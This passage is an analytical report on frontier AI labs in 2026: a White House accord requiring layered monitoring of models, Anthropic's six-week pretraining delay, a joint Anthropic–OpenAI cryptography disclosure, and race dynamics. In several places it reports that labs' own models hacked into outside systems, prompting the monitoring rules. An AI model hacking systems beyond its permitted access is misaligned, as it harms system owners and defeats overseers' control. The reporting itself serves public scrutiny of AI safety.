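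A day later, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The monitoring must ensure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".

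That wording points to what prompted the accord, since four of the six companies had disclosed hacking by their own models in the previous ten weeks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Surprises clearly played a part, and they led to more checking, but the accord contains no limit on speed and no penalties. In Gan's model, it leaves the race as fast as before because each lab still gains as much from hurrying.

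At the signing, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In the models, competitors cut the most corners when the loser gets nothing. If the companies believe Trump, they have a strong motive to hurry even if progress is very hard to predict. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

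### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The company would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that the company had acted "proactively". Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

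By the company's account, no surprise triggered this decision. But in September the same man had said that faster progress and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind, so surprises are part of the background. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that METR, an outside organization, had recently found Anthropic improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

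Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and said it would wait 14 days before using each newly trained one to help develop its successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment work.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that luck matters much more than small differences in speed. In Gan's model, if three labs are level and one reaches the end of the takeoff six weeks later than it otherwise would have, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 31 percent. If the contest were four times as decisive, its chance would fall to 25 percent.

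Delaying one training run by six weeks may delay AI progress by much less. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The figure could be this low because other research at Anthropic can continue, other labs carry on as before, and a training run that starts later can use more chips. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows by about 17 percent in six weeks.

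If Anthropic's own arrival also slips by only two or three days, its chance of winning in Gan's model falls by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The delay would then do the company little harm, but such a short slip would also give the rest of the world little extra time. The delay could still be useful if Anthropic makes its next model much harder to steal.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blogger at Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had described the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing on October 26. The blogger takes this as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent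 on the day of the essay, but a large index was adding the stock that day, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the essay caused.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) offered two other explanations. One wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a model and would have moved its chips to the later stages of training anyway. Another thought Anthropic could slow down because its rivals had. In this commenter's view, OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems, and Chinese companies were falling behind because American labs had made their models harder to copy. If so, Anthropic became more careful because it could see that nobody was about to overtake it, which is easier to see when progress is predictable.

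Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to copy them. He denies that the strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build an unsafe kind. A Race to the Top would make some kinds of caution a competitive advantage, whether progress was smooth or sudden. It works best for a company in the lead, though, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

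### A discovery that two labs made separately

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, came more directly from a leap in ability than any other step taken in the second half of 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

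The discovery came after months of AI breakthroughs in mathematics, so the companies may have half expected something like it. Anyone relying on the older cryptography had much less warning. Both labs were cautious about what they published and how soon they upgraded their own security, but neither kind of caution slows the development of stronger models.

Caution may also have been easier because both labs made the discovery, though a shared surprise doesn't weaken the motive to hurry. If only one company had found the weaknesses, it would have had to decide alone whether to give up an advantage over its rival.

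### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Two companies took nearly all of these steps within five months, while watching each other, and most of the steps followed from the same few incidents. The steps are therefore closer to one case than to half a dozen, and they can't show how Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs would respond to a surprise.

The reasons also come from the companies themselves. OpenAI was facing a lawsuit and a Senate hearing when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had been a public company for eleven days when it explained its delay, so both had an incentive to present their decisions as responsible. Careless decisions are much less visible, and companies would not have announced it if surprises also led them to cut corners in 2026. On the day of the accord, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety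 warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Above all, nobody can see what the same companies would have done if progress had been smooth. In 2026, AI advanced quickly and unpredictably while becoming more dangerous and more profitable, and any of these changes could have affected how careful the labs were. OpenAI's shift from expecting a leap to expecting gradual progress doesn't provide a clean comparison, because the company also had far more users and far more at stake in 2025 than in 2019.

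Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. It would show what a team believed about its rivals when it decided to run or skip a test, and how much it thought the delay from testing would hurt its chances against them. Evaluators with employee-like access could collect this evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it has fallen short of what they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.
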